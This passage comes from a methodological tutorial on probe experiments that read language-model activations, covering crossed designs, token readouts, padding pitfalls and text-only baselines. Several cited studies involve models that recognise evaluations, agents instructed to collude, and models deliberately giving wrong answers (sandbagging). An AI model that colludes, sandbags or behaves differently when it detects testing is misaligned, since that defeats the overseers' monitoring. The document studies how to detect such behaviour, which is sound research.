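To make a claim that doesn't depend on one question, she puts both questions after every scenario and keeps honesty as the label. This crossed design has four cells of 100 prompts each. When the data is split into training and test sets by scenario, a classifier that detects only the question now gets exactly 50% accuracy, because each question follows 20 honest and 20 dishonest test scenarios.

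The difference between the class averages is $2e_H$, which includes neither the question's effect nor the interaction. Because the direction has to work for both questions, the difference in the table is only 6 − 5 = 1, half as large as with question A alone.

The same 400 prompts support three labels:

| Cell (100 prompts each) | Honest character | Question A | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, question A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
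| Honest, question B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest, question A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dishonest, question B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the three columns predicts either of the others. The last column corresponds to the interaction, which has no natural meaning here because one question is about honesty and the other is about work.

If she has already trained a classifier on the original two cells, she can test it on the other two. Its cut-off is 6, halfway between 9 and 3. Honest scenarios with question B average 3, so the classifier labels them dishonest. Dishonest scenarios with question A average 7, so it labels them honest. If we ignore the spread within each cell, its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A classifier that relied on honesty would have stayed near 100%.

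Crossing protects only against the properties she crosses. If the dishonest stories are also longer, length still predicts the label in all four cells. The design also uses only two questions, and Noël's results on wording suggest that she should use several versions of each.

### Repair with an exclusive-or

The match column becomes meaningful if the questions are "Is she honest?" and "Is she dishonest?" and the label is the correct answer. That answer is yes when an honest character is paired with the first question or a dishonest character with the second, and no in the other two cells. Predicting the label from only the scenario or only the question gives 50% accuracy. The tokeniser may split "dishonest" into more tokens than "honest", so she again pads both questions to the same length.

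A linear classifier can do better than 50% without any interaction, however. If the activation is only a sum of effects, the classifier's score for a prompt is $t_s+c_q$, one number for the scenario plus one for the question, and it outputs "yes" when the sum is positive. To get both prompts of an honest scenario right, it needs

$$t_s+c_{\text{honest?}}>0>t_s+c_{\text{dishonest?}},$$

which requires $c_{\text{honest?}}>c_{\text{dishonest?}}$. Both prompts of a dishonest scenario come out right only if $c_{\text{dishonest?}}>c_{\text{honest?}}$. Since only one of these can hold, every scenario in one of the two groups has at least one wrong answer, and the accuracy can't exceed 75%.

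Therefore, only a score reliably above 75% shows that a linear classifier has used an interaction. The same ceiling applies to a linear text-only baseline that adds up a weight for each word, because the prompt's words are the scenario's words plus the question's. The ceiling also matters for Marks's finding. A reader of the post tried to replicate it in a different model, using the name "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. The classifiers scored above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the exclusive-or. According to another comment, a classifier can reach about 75% by computing "or" instead, since "or" and exclusive-or differ in only one of the four cases.

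A score of 95% would show that the model has combined the question with the scenario, but the classifier may be detecting that the next word is "yes" rather than a representation of honesty. She can test this by running the same classifier on unrelated questions with known answers, such as "Is Paris in France?". If it works there too, it detects a general yes or no. She should also keep the words "honest" and "dishonest" out of the stories, because otherwise the model could get the right answer by matching words. Contrast pairs with an appended "Yes" or "No" have a similar exclusive-or structure.

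### Devbunova's crossed dataset

Devbunova's study of whether models detect evaluations shows both what crossing can expose and what it can leave hidden. Devbunova crossed the prompt's context (evaluation or deployment) with its format (a rigid benchmark template or free text). The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the classifiers were logistic regressions. The standard classifier, which mistook reformatted chat requests for evaluations, had seen only benchmark questions and casual chat requests in training. Devbunova trained a second one on all four cells. At layer 24, the two classified the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

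| Prompts | Context | Format | Trained on two cells | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First turns of dialogues from MuTual | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| First turns of user chats from ShareGPT | deployment | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

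The standard classifier was wrong almost every time on the two cells missing from its training data, as expected if it detects format. The results were nearly the same at the other layers Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31.

Length doesn't explain the result. Chat requests originally had a median of 113 characters, against 248 for benchmark questions, but Devbunova matched the two length distributions by sampling. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the classifier labelled almost none of the requests as evaluation when a language model rewrote them in formal academic prose without the benchmark template. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in. Removing these raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the leaked answers had reduced the measured effect of format.

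The apparent repair in the last column of the table doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the classifier learned the underlying concept. The test items were a random fifth of the same four sets of prompts, so the classifier had seen every source in training. Only the two deployment cells come from ShareGPT, so a classifier that recognised ShareGPT's typical subjects would get all four cells right without any information about evaluation.

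Each of the two added cells also has its own peculiarities. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only the benchmark-style deployment prompts, so its phrasing could mark them as deployment. The MuTual prompts are single opening turns from dialogues and are shorter than the others, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard contrast. She calls them a proxy for conversational evaluation. An isolated line of dialogue seems to contain little that would show someone is testing the model, so the 100% score on this cell looks more like recognition of MuTual than of evaluation.

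Devbunova ran both classifiers on 920 prompts from outside these sources, taken from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither classified any of them as evaluation. These are test prompts by origin, so the repaired classifier got every one wrong. But they are harmful requests that a malicious user might type, so "deployment" is a defensible label for someone who sees only the text. The result doesn't settle whether the classifier learned the sources, but it gives no support to the idea that the classifier learned evaluation in general.

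A stronger test would leave out whole sources. Devbunova could, for instance, train without GSM8K and MuTual, then test on GSM8K and a different collection of dialogues. Another option is to build each pair from a single task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this, deriving its direction from 16 pairs of prompts that present the same task once as a request for help and once as a test. Source and subject can't predict the label within a pair, but the wording still can, since the evaluation version may explicitly mention a benchmark or test. The paper then tests the direction on real conversations from WildChat and on the benchmarks GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MASK. Separating WildChat from the benchmarks wouldn't rule out a reliance on format, because real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in format.

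### Shi's moral questions

Crossing two properties can't remove the influence of wording if the wording is itself the label. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested whether language models represent two styles of moral reasoning separately. Each prompt contained a scenario and a question that referred either to a rule ("Given the social rule that…") or to consequences ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved…"). Shi crossed this style with the correct judgement, permissive or prohibitive, and used 180 training prompts for each of the four combinations. Shi then trained logistic regressions on the final token's activation from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

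At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score along the style direction correlated at 0.90 with style and 0.03 with judgement. The judgement direction showed the reverse pattern, and the other two models gave similar results. The crossing therefore showed that the style classifier wasn't detecting whether the action was acceptable. But style is a property of the question's text, so this direction captures $f_q$, the effect of the question. Shi acknowledges that a model which separates the conditions has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

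The text-only baselines show how much the words alone could explain. On test prompts with the training templates, the activation classifier scored 100%, and so did two classifiers that received only counts of single words or of word pairs. Shi then wrote 32 items with new phrasings:

| Classifier for style | Same templates | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, layer 10 | 100% | 59.4% |
| Single words | 100% | 50.0% |
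| Word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Hand-written keyword list | 87.9% | 75.0% |

On new phrasings, the activation classifier got 19 of 32 answers right, against 16 for the stronger of the two word-count baselines and 24 for the keyword list. Its lead over the stronger word-count baseline is therefore 9.4 percentage points. Shi gives that lead as 15.6 points, which is actually the lead over the weaker one. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about 19% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the activations add anything.

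Shi also held out each of the four sources of scenarios in turn, training the classifier on the other three and testing it on the held-out one. It scored between 90% and 100% on three sources but 51.7% on the deontology part of the ETHICS benchmark, where questions of both styles begin with "Given that". A classifier that depended on the opening words of the question would fail on exactly this source. Shi reports an average of 96.7%, which excludes the deontology source; including it lowers the average to 85.4%. Style is also partly predictable from the source, because Shi balanced the cells over the whole dataset but not within each source.

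Shi's stronger evidence comes from adding the style direction to the activations while the model answers. On average, this moved the model's preference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" by 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. The direction therefore affects answers, but a direction that encoded only the question's wording could have produced the same shift, since rewriting the question from one style to the other had an effect of comparable size.

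### When the label is what the model does next

A researcher can choose which question follows a scenario, but not whether the model answers it correctly. With deterministic sampling, a prompt always produces the same answer, so she can't put the same text in both classes. The text may then predict the label, and she has to measure how well.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they took the activation at the question's last token, before the model began to answer. They then let the model answer, marked each answer right or wrong, and built a difference-of-means classifier from the two groups of activations. For comparison, they trained other classifiers only on an embedding of the question's text from a separate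 OpenAI model.

On TriviaQA, the trivia dataset used for training, the classifier on activations had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83. The better of the text-based classifiers scored higher for every model, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.90. So for familiar kinds of question, these scores are no evidence that the activations contain anything about the model's own knowledge that isn't available from the text.

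The evidence for such information comes from subjects the classifiers weren't trained on. When the models were asked which country a city belongs to, the activation classifier trained on trivia predicted whether their answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88, while the text-based classifiers reached at most 0.71. On simple arithmetic, the activation classifier scored 0.78 to 0.86, and the text-based ones were near chance or below it. However, for one model, a text-based classifier did better on questions about Olympic medals. On GSM8K's mathematical word problems, the activation classifier scored only 0.50 to 0.60.

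Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a signal of the model's confidence, partly because questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. A simpler explanation could be that the direction tracks how well known the subject is. When they asked one model for people's birth years, the correct answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A direction that tracks fame would also carry over to questions about cities, and it would predict the success of almost any language model. To test this explanation, one could check whether a model's activations predict its own errors better than they predict another model's errors on the same questions.

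Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. Their predictor used a sentence-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store most of the answers. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Part of the explanation is that a model can be strong in science and weak in history, so the subject of a question predicts the result. The type of question also predicts it, because guessing succeeds half the time when there are two options and almost never when the question is open-ended.

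Holding out whole subjects reduces this influence. On ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, the small model's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the training and test questions came from different domains. The AUROC of a classifier on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, so its lead over the small model grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues attribute this lead to the model's awareness of what it knows. But Llama is also much better than the small model at understanding the question, which could account for some of the lead.

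## Place the question and choose the tokens to read

A question's wording can affect a classifier's score only if it affects the activations the classifier receives. Whether it can do so depends on where the question appears and which tokens' activations the researcher reads. The researcher can put the question before or after the scenario, leave it out, or write it as an instruction in the system prompt, the text at the start of a chat that sets the model's role.

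The table combines these placements with four readout positions. "Leak" means that the classifier can detect the wording if it differs between the classes.

| Placement | Average over the scenario | Last scenario token | Final prompt token | Average over the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | Scenario only; no leak | Whole scenario; no leak | Whole scenario; no leak | Scenario only; no leak |
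| Question after | Scenario only; no leak | Whole scenario; no leak | Scenario and question; leak | Scenario and question; leak through the question's tokens |
| Question before | Scenario and question; leak | Scenario and question; leak | Scenario and question; leak | Scenario and question; leak through all tokens |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Scenario and instruction; leak | Scenario and instruction; leak | Scenario and instruction; leak | Scenario and instruction; leak through all tokens |

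If every prompt contains the same question, the question's wording can't reveal the label, wherever the question is placed and whichever tokens are read. In a crossed design, which pairs every question with every scenario, the classifier can still detect the wording, but the wording no longer predicts the label. Wherever the question is placed, the classifier may still rely on differences in the scenarios' own vocabulary.

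The first two columns also differ in how much of the story they reflect. If a character tells a lie at token 60, the activations of the 59 tokens before it can't reflect the lie, and they make up 74% of the scenario's average. The forum post *Try training token-level probes* describes a small test of this problem with true and false answers in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A classifier trained with every token of a false answer labelled false did badly. Classifiers trained on the average or on the last token did better, about equally well. The best classifier was trained on labels marking the exact false words. It beat the averaging classifier even at judging whole answers, although the two had different test sets.

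### Read the scenario before any question

To find out what a model computes without being asked, the researcher leaves out the question and reads the activations on the scenario's tokens. She can also add a question after the scenario and ignore the question's tokens. The causal mask stops the scenario's tokens from attending to later ones, so their activations are the same either way.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used arithmetic in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* to study when a model works out an answer. Their prompts listed equations and then asked for one variable, as in "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?". For each token and layer, they trained a linear classifier on 10,000 problems to predict a variable's value, and tested it on 2,000 more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers predicted the value of B with over 90% accuracy at B's own equation, before the question appeared. A requires two steps,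 and accuracy for A reached only 54.7% before the model began to write out its solution, then rose to 100% as it wrote.

Some problems included an equation that the answer didn't require, and the classifier also decoded its value, with 99.1% accuracy. The model had been given three solved problems of the same form, so it could have predicted which variable the query would name. When Kudo and colleagues gave it 50 solved problems of mixed forms instead, accuracy was 99.8%. The model apparently solved the easy equations whether or not the answer required them.

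They also replaced the activations that encoded B with activations from a problem where B had a different value. The model's final answer always changed to match, unless they forced it to keep the written steps of the original problem. So the early result affected the answer only through the written steps.

Honesty could resemble either variable. A high score at token 80 would show that honesty, or something correlated with it, is decodable before the question appears. If the score is low, the model might still compute honesty once a question makes it relevant. The result counts as unprompted only if nothing earlier in the prompt raises the subject, as a system prompt about spotting liars or a few solved examples would.

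### Put the same question after every scenario

A fixed question gives every prompt the same final words, and the model needs information about the concept at that point to answer it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this design in *Representation Engineering*. Their template began "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following", continued with the passage, and ended "The amount of [concept] is". By default they took the activation at the last token.

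They then paired the passages, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and used the direction along which these differences varied most. This method needs no labels, which makes the fixed template especially important. If half the passages had come with a different question, the direction of greatest variation could easily have separated the questions instead.

Zou and colleagues also considered reading the token that names the concept. In a test on passages that varied in how pleasant they were, classifiers had high accuracy in the middle layers when reading the word "happiness", and in the middle and later layers when reading the last token. The template names the concept twice, but only the second mention is usable in a causal model. The first comes before the passage, so its activation is the same in every prompt and a classifier reading it would score at chance.

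Because the opening line introduces the concept before the passage, the passage's activations are no longer unprompted. A researcher who wants both unprompted and prompted readings from the same prompt should put the question only at the end.

She would lose little by doing so, according to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). Tillman and Mossing trained logistic regressions on activations from a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and positive film reviews. Adding a question after the passage improved the classifiers, especially when there were few training examples. Also adding an instruction before the passage improved them only slightly more.

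Part of the gain may have come from a change of format. Tillman and Mossing converted chat passages to plain text when they added a question, but left them in chat format when they didn't.

With a fixed yes-or-no question, the classifier may simply detect the answer that the model is about to give. Tillman and Mossing therefore compared their classifiers with the model's own preference for "Yes" over "No". The classifiers were much better than the model's stated judgement at detecting wrong answers to factual questions, so they must have also used something else. That could have been the subject or difficulty of the question, as in the study by Seo and colleagues, rather than the model's knowledge of its own errors. The dataset included only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, so the question alone determined the label.

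### Put the question before the scenario

When the question comes before the scenario, the activations on the scenario's tokens can depend on the question. The question's own activations are the same whatever scenario follows.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested how the order of the passage and question affects reading comprehension in 21 causal models with up to 9 billion parameters, using four multiple-choice datasets. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came first. When the question and answer options came first, they averaged 54.5%, about the same as with no passage. Bidirectional models such as BERT showed almost no difference.

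Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points lost, which supports the explanation that the options' tokens need access to the passage. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options' tokens from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the score with the order reversed.

The order can also change which tokens supply the answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text, on 250 pairs of yes-or-no questions. With the question last, blocking the answer position's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. With the question first, the same block had no effect, but blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, probably because the activations at the image's tokens already contained information about the question. If the same holds for text, placing the question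 first could change how the model processes the scenario.

It would also carry its own wording into the scenario's activations. With the question at tokens 1 to 12 and the scenario at tokens 13 to 92, the output of one first-layer attention head at scenario token $i$ is

$$\text{output}_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,c_i+\alpha_i\,m_q.$$

This is the earlier formula for token 92, except that $c_i$ averages only over the scenario so far. The question's contribution $\alpha_i m_q$ now appears at every scenario token, so a classifier that distinguishes question A from question B at those tokens can score close to 100% instead of exactly 50%.

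Ending every prompt with the same words makes the final token identical but doesn't keep the question out of its activations. If the researcher adds "The answer is" to every prompt and reads the activations at "is", attention still brings in the question, just as it did at the shared question mark. Even if the closing words attended only to the scenario, they would pick up the question from the scenario's activations.

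Despite the leak, she needs to put the question first to test whether a question about honesty changes how the model represents the character while it reads. The mask rules out that effect when the question comes afterwards. She can put question A before all 200 scenarios, train a classifier for honesty at token 92, and then do the same with question B. The question is constant within each run, so its wording can't predict the label. If honesty is easier to decode with question A than with question B, the choice of question has changed the representation.

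Suppose the classifier gets 34 of 40 test scenarios right under A and 28 under B, with 8 right only under A and 2 right only under B (invented numbers). If the question made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. She should therefore rotate the test set until it covers all 200 scenarios. She should also repeat the comparison with an unrelated property, such as whether the story takes place indoors, because one question might make every property of the scenario easier to decode.

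### Give an instruction in the system prompt

An instruction in the system prompt can affect activations at the same tokens as a question placed first, but it usually tells the model how to behave. Zou and colleagues put similar instructions in the user's message to study what they call functions, such as the model's own honesty. They placed the same responses after an instruction that called for the function and after a reference instruction that didn't, then took activations from the response tokens. Since only the instruction differed, the direction computed from these activations could reflect the instruction's wording as well as the function.

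An experiment on collusion, posted on a forum, had the same difficulty. It gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 200 prompts from NARCBench-Core, a dataset in which several AI agents deliberate as a committee. The prompts came in matched pairs with the same scenario and response format, differing only in the system prompt's role instruction, which told the agent either to act honestly or to collude. The label therefore recorded which instruction the agent had received, regardless of what it then did.

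A text-only baseline clearly separated the two kinds of system prompt, mainly because the colluders' instructions named the option they were told to push. But logistic regressions on the final token's activation had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.66, depending on the layer. So a probe can score low even when the prompt's wording could reveal the class. The named option changed between scenarios, so the two classes may not have differed in a consistent direction, as they do when each class has a single fixed question. The random split may also have put one prompt of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, which tends to lower the score.

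When the researchers held out one scenario at a time, the average AUROC fell by at most 0.06, to between 0.55 and 0.63. They took the drop as a sign that the classifiers relied on features of particular scenarios. But it may be noise, because each held-out scenario had only four prompts, and the results varied enough across the 50 scenarios to give each average a standard error of about 0.05.

A safer design trains the classifier on prompts that contain the instructions and tests it on prompts without them, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does. A direction that encoded only phrases such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" would detect little in the paper's test prompts.

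### Check whether the result depends on the readout

The best readout depends on the task. EleutherAI, a research group, compared classifiers that read average activations with classifiers that read last-token activations in two small Gemma models. Averages did better on one collection of datasets, which included news topics and customers' banking queries. The last token did better on another collection, Neurons-In-A-Haystack. Tillman and Mossing also found that averaging over the passage was much worse than reading the last token.

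The classifier can also learn how much weight to give each token by computing attention weights over the prompt. When EleutherAI tested this kind of classifier with eight attention heads, it usually beat averaging on the first collection but had no clear advantage over the last token on the second. In a dataset of biographies, it gave more weight to words that indicate gender. In the example, such a classifier could learn to put its weight on the word "honest" in question A, so the researcher should give it only the scenario's tokens.

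The readout can also reverse a conclusion. A 2026 forum experiment trained classifiers for deception on 287 role-playing responses, then tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions. In some of these, the model deliberately gave wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. The experimenter also replaced each response with a fixed sentence that contained only the chosen answer, and kept the original label. The activations came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the AUROCs were:

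| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence seems to improve detection when the classifier reads the whole response but harm it when the classifier reads only the last four tokens. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448.

Neither readout gave a useful detector, and the experiment can't show which comes closer to measuring deception. The fixed sentence removed the reasoning that had justified the label. A question's source dataset alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, so the classifiers may have been responding to the dataset.

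In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the results for one model, Nemotron3-49B, also depend on which tokens are read. At the last token, its AUROC for telling tests from real conversations was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in all later ones, whereas the other five models did best in deeper layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead, Nemotron's middle layers separated the two groups, but in the wrong order, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A cut-off chosen on two benchmarks had the wrong orientation on a third. The paper suggests that the model's later training may have spread the information over more tokens, but leaves the cause open.

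Two tokens that both seem to be the last one can give different results. A chat model's software surrounds the user's message with special tokens, called the chat template, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the template after it in three chat models, using harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones that they had refused.

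When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the template they were closer to those for harmless requests it had answered. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the end of the request mainly encodes harmfulness and the end of the template mainly encodes refusal. A researcher who read the template's last token would therefore mainly measure refusal rather than whether the model detects harm.

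She should choose the readout before looking at the test results, or choose it on separate validation scenarios. Four readouts at each of 32 layers give 128 classifiers. Even if all of them performed at chance, we would expect about ten to reach 62.5% accuracy or more on 40 test prompts.

### Avoid reading the wrong token

Researchers often select the final token with the index −1, the last entry in a list. In a chat model, this is usually a template token, so the classifier reads the activations there instead of at the last word of the scenario or question. The template also affects the model's behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues removed the tokens after the request, Llama-3-8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%. A researcher who deletes the template to simplify the prompt may therefore be studying different behaviour.

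Some templates insert a default system message when the researcher supplies none. If one class has a custom system prompt and the other has none, the default message appears only in the second class and becomes another string that predicts the label.

Code can also split a conversation in the wrong place. In the forum experiment on pooling, some training examples contained the beginning of a reply that the model was supposed to continue, but the code started a new reply instead. The experimenter had to rerun the analysis to learn that correcting this changed the main difference only from 0.400 to 0.395.

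Padding causes larger errors. To process prompts of different lengths together, software fills up the shorter ones with meaningless tokens, either on the right or on the left. Suppose question B has only 8 tokens again:

| Prompt | Padding | Scenario ends at | Question ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, either side | none | 80 | 92 |
| Question B, right side | 89 to 92 | 80 | 88 |
| Question B, left side | 1 to 4 | 84 | 92 |

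With padding on the right, position 92 holds a question mark in A's prompts and a padding token in B's. With padding on the left, position 92 holds the question mark in both, but position 80 now holds the scenario's 76th token in B's prompts. A classifier could then separate the questions at position 80, which the researcher believes is the end of the scenario, where the score should be exactly 50%. She might mistake this for evidence that the question changed the scenario's activations.

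Averages must also leave out the padding. Padding on the right can't affect the real tokens because it comes after them, but padding on the left comes before them, so the software needs an additional mask to stop the real tokens from attending to it.

Left padding can also change the position numbers the model receives. If the software counts the padding, the scenario in B's prompts starts at position 5 instead of 1. In models with a learned vector for each position, such as GPT-2, this changes the activations. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, in which position affects attention only through the distance between tokens, so shifting every token equally changes the activations only by rounding error. Putting questions of different lengths before the scenario shifts its position numbers even without padding.

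Joining two pieces of text can change their tokens, as it did in the triage study. In *Try training token-level probes*, a missing space between the question and answer produced unusual tokens, which the classifier sometimes wrongly marked as false.

The safest way to find the scenario's last token is by character position. Many tokenisers report which characters each token covers, so the code can look up the token that contains the scenario's final character. Before training, the researcher should print the selected token and its neighbours for several prompts from each class, including the shortest and the longest.

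## Run the controls that show whether the classifier reads the question

A classifier on the activations at token 92 could label every test prompt correctly in either a flawed study or a sound one. In the flawed study, question A follows every honest scenario, question B follows every dishonest one, and the activations contain nothing about honesty itself. In the sound study, both questions follow every scenario, the label is honesty, and the activations encode it.

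The table gives the score that each control should produce in the two studies. These values follow from the design; nobody has measured them.

| Control | Flawed study | Sound study | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the prompt's words alone | 100% | About 50%, if honest and dishonest stories share a vocabulary | Cues in word order or meaning |
| Give the trained classifier the questions without a story | "Honest" for A, "dishonest" for B | Same output for both | Misleading cues in the stories |
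| Predict the question from the scenario's tokens | Exactly 50% | Exactly 50% | Everything except errors in the code |
| Compare the scenario's activations under A and B | Equal up to rounding | Equal up to rounding | Everything except errors in the code |
| Predict honesty from the scenario's tokens | About 50% | Usually above 50% | Honesty that the model computes only when asked |
| Keep all versions of a scenario in the same split | Near 100% | Near 100% | Questions that recur in the test set |
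| Test on unseen wordings | Near 50% if the classifier detects particular words, near 100% if it detects the question's topic | Near 100% | Labels that follow the question's topic |
| Test on dishonest stories with A and honest ones with B | Near 0% | Near 100% | Other properties of honest stories |
| Shuffle all labels and retrain | About 50% | About 50% | Any real signal of the wrong kind |
| Shuffle labels only among prompts with the same question | Near 100% | About 50% | Misleading cues in the stories |
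| Plot accuracy by layer at token 92 | 50% at layer 0, then near 100% | 50% at layer 0, then near 100% | The question, which attention brings in |
| Plot accuracy by layer for the whole-prompt average | Near 100% from layer 0 | About 50% at layer 0, then rising | Cues that need several words together |

Several of these controls train a new classifier on the same prompts, so they show which cues the dataset contains but not which ones the original classifier uses. To find that out, the researcher has to run the original classifier, without retraining it, on prompts where the question and the character's honesty point to different labels.

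### Train a classifier on the words alone

A text-only baseline receives the prompt's words and no activations. The usual version is called TF-IDF. It turns each prompt into a list with one number per vocabulary word,

$$v_w=n_w\,\log\frac{N}{N_w},$$

where $n_w$ is how often word $w$ occurs in the prompt, $N$ is the number of training prompts and $N_w$ is how many of them contain the word. (Software packages use slight variants.) Logistic regression then learns one weight per word. In the flawed study, provided the stories avoid the word "honest", it occurs in all 80 honest training prompts and in none of the dishonest ones, so a single weight is enough for 100%. In the sound study the word is equally common in both classes, and any score above 50% has to come from the stories.

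Character sequences can make a stronger text baseline than single words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained text-only classifiers to recognise unsafe requests, on the same folds as its activation classifiers. It tried single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of 3 to 5 characters, and the prompt's length, and the character sequences did best. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also used prompt length as a baseline, along with the presence of special tokens.

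A sentence embedding, a vector that a separate model computes for a whole text, can capture similarities in meaning that word counts miss, but it isn't necessarily a better baseline. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), which sorted questions by the level of thinking they demand, embeddings reached 62% and word counts 73%. She should run several baselines and report the classifier's lead over the strongest, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does.

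That lead is often much smaller than the lead over chance. The table adds results from *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which classified requests to an assistant, and *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which classified emotions.

| Task | Chance | Strongest text-only baseline | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten emotions | 10% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Six levels of thinking | 16.7% | 73% | about 90% |
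| Eight kinds of request | 12.5% | 86.0% | 92.5% to 94.8% |

On some tasks, a classifier trained on word counts does almost as well as one trained on activations. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained classifiers to detect flattering or overly agreeable responses. Word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation classifier's AUROC for Gemma-3-12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.

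A strong word-count baseline doesn't prove that the activation classifier relies on the same words, but it means the classifier's accuracy is no longer evidence that it relies on anything else. A weak baseline is harder to interpret, because word counts have to learn the relevance of every word from the labelled prompts, while the language model has already learned which words are similar. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.90 when trained on about 5,000 labels and 0.84 when trained on 500. With only 160 training scenarios, they may miss a difference in vocabulary that a classifier on activations detects easily.

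A classifier that succeeds on a new kind of text may still be relying on word cues. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, compared ways of predicting properties of a model's written reasoning. Word counts were among the best methods when the test data came from a different source than the training data.

The choice of layer can inflate the classifier's lead over the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* subtracts the strongest baseline's accuracy from the accuracy at the best layer. If a researcher picks that layer using the test prompts, its high accuracy will be partly due to chance, and the baseline involves no choice of layer. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer within the training folds. Its activation classifiers beat word counts by only a modest margin before the model reasoned about its decision, and by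 a much larger one afterwards. But the baseline counted only the words in the input text, and one that also counted those in the reasoning might have closed the gap.

### Measure what the activations add to the words

Subtracting one accuracy from another can also hide a real contribution. Suppose word counts and activations each give the right label for 30 of 40 test scenarios, but both are right on only 22 (invented numbers). The accuracies are equal, yet each method gets 8 scenarios right that the other gets wrong.

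Conditional probing, a method from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, addresses this. It trains one classifier on the baseline features $B$ joined to the activations $h$, and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, and reports

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

The activations then only need to supply what the baseline lacks. If performance is the negative of the average loss, this difference estimates

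$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,h),$$

where $Y$ is the label and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss that any classifier of the chosen type $\mathcal V$, such as a linear one, can reach.

The restriction to a type of classifier is essential. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can only make the text's information about the label easier to extract, not add to it. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the plain version but is useless to a reader without the key.

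They tested the method on RoBERTa, a bidirectional language model, with the word embeddings as the baseline. When they subtracted the baseline's score from each layer's, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the embeddings faded, while the information the model had added from context persisted into deeper layers. In ELMo, an older model with two contextual layers, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, a decline half as large.

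In the flawed study, the words of the question already determine the label, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)$ is zero and the activations can't add anything, even if they encode honesty perfectly. A result of zero therefore means only that this dataset can't be used to test whether they do. In the sound study, if the vocabulary is balanced, the words leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. Activations that reduce the loss to 0.3 bits would contribute 0.7 bits.

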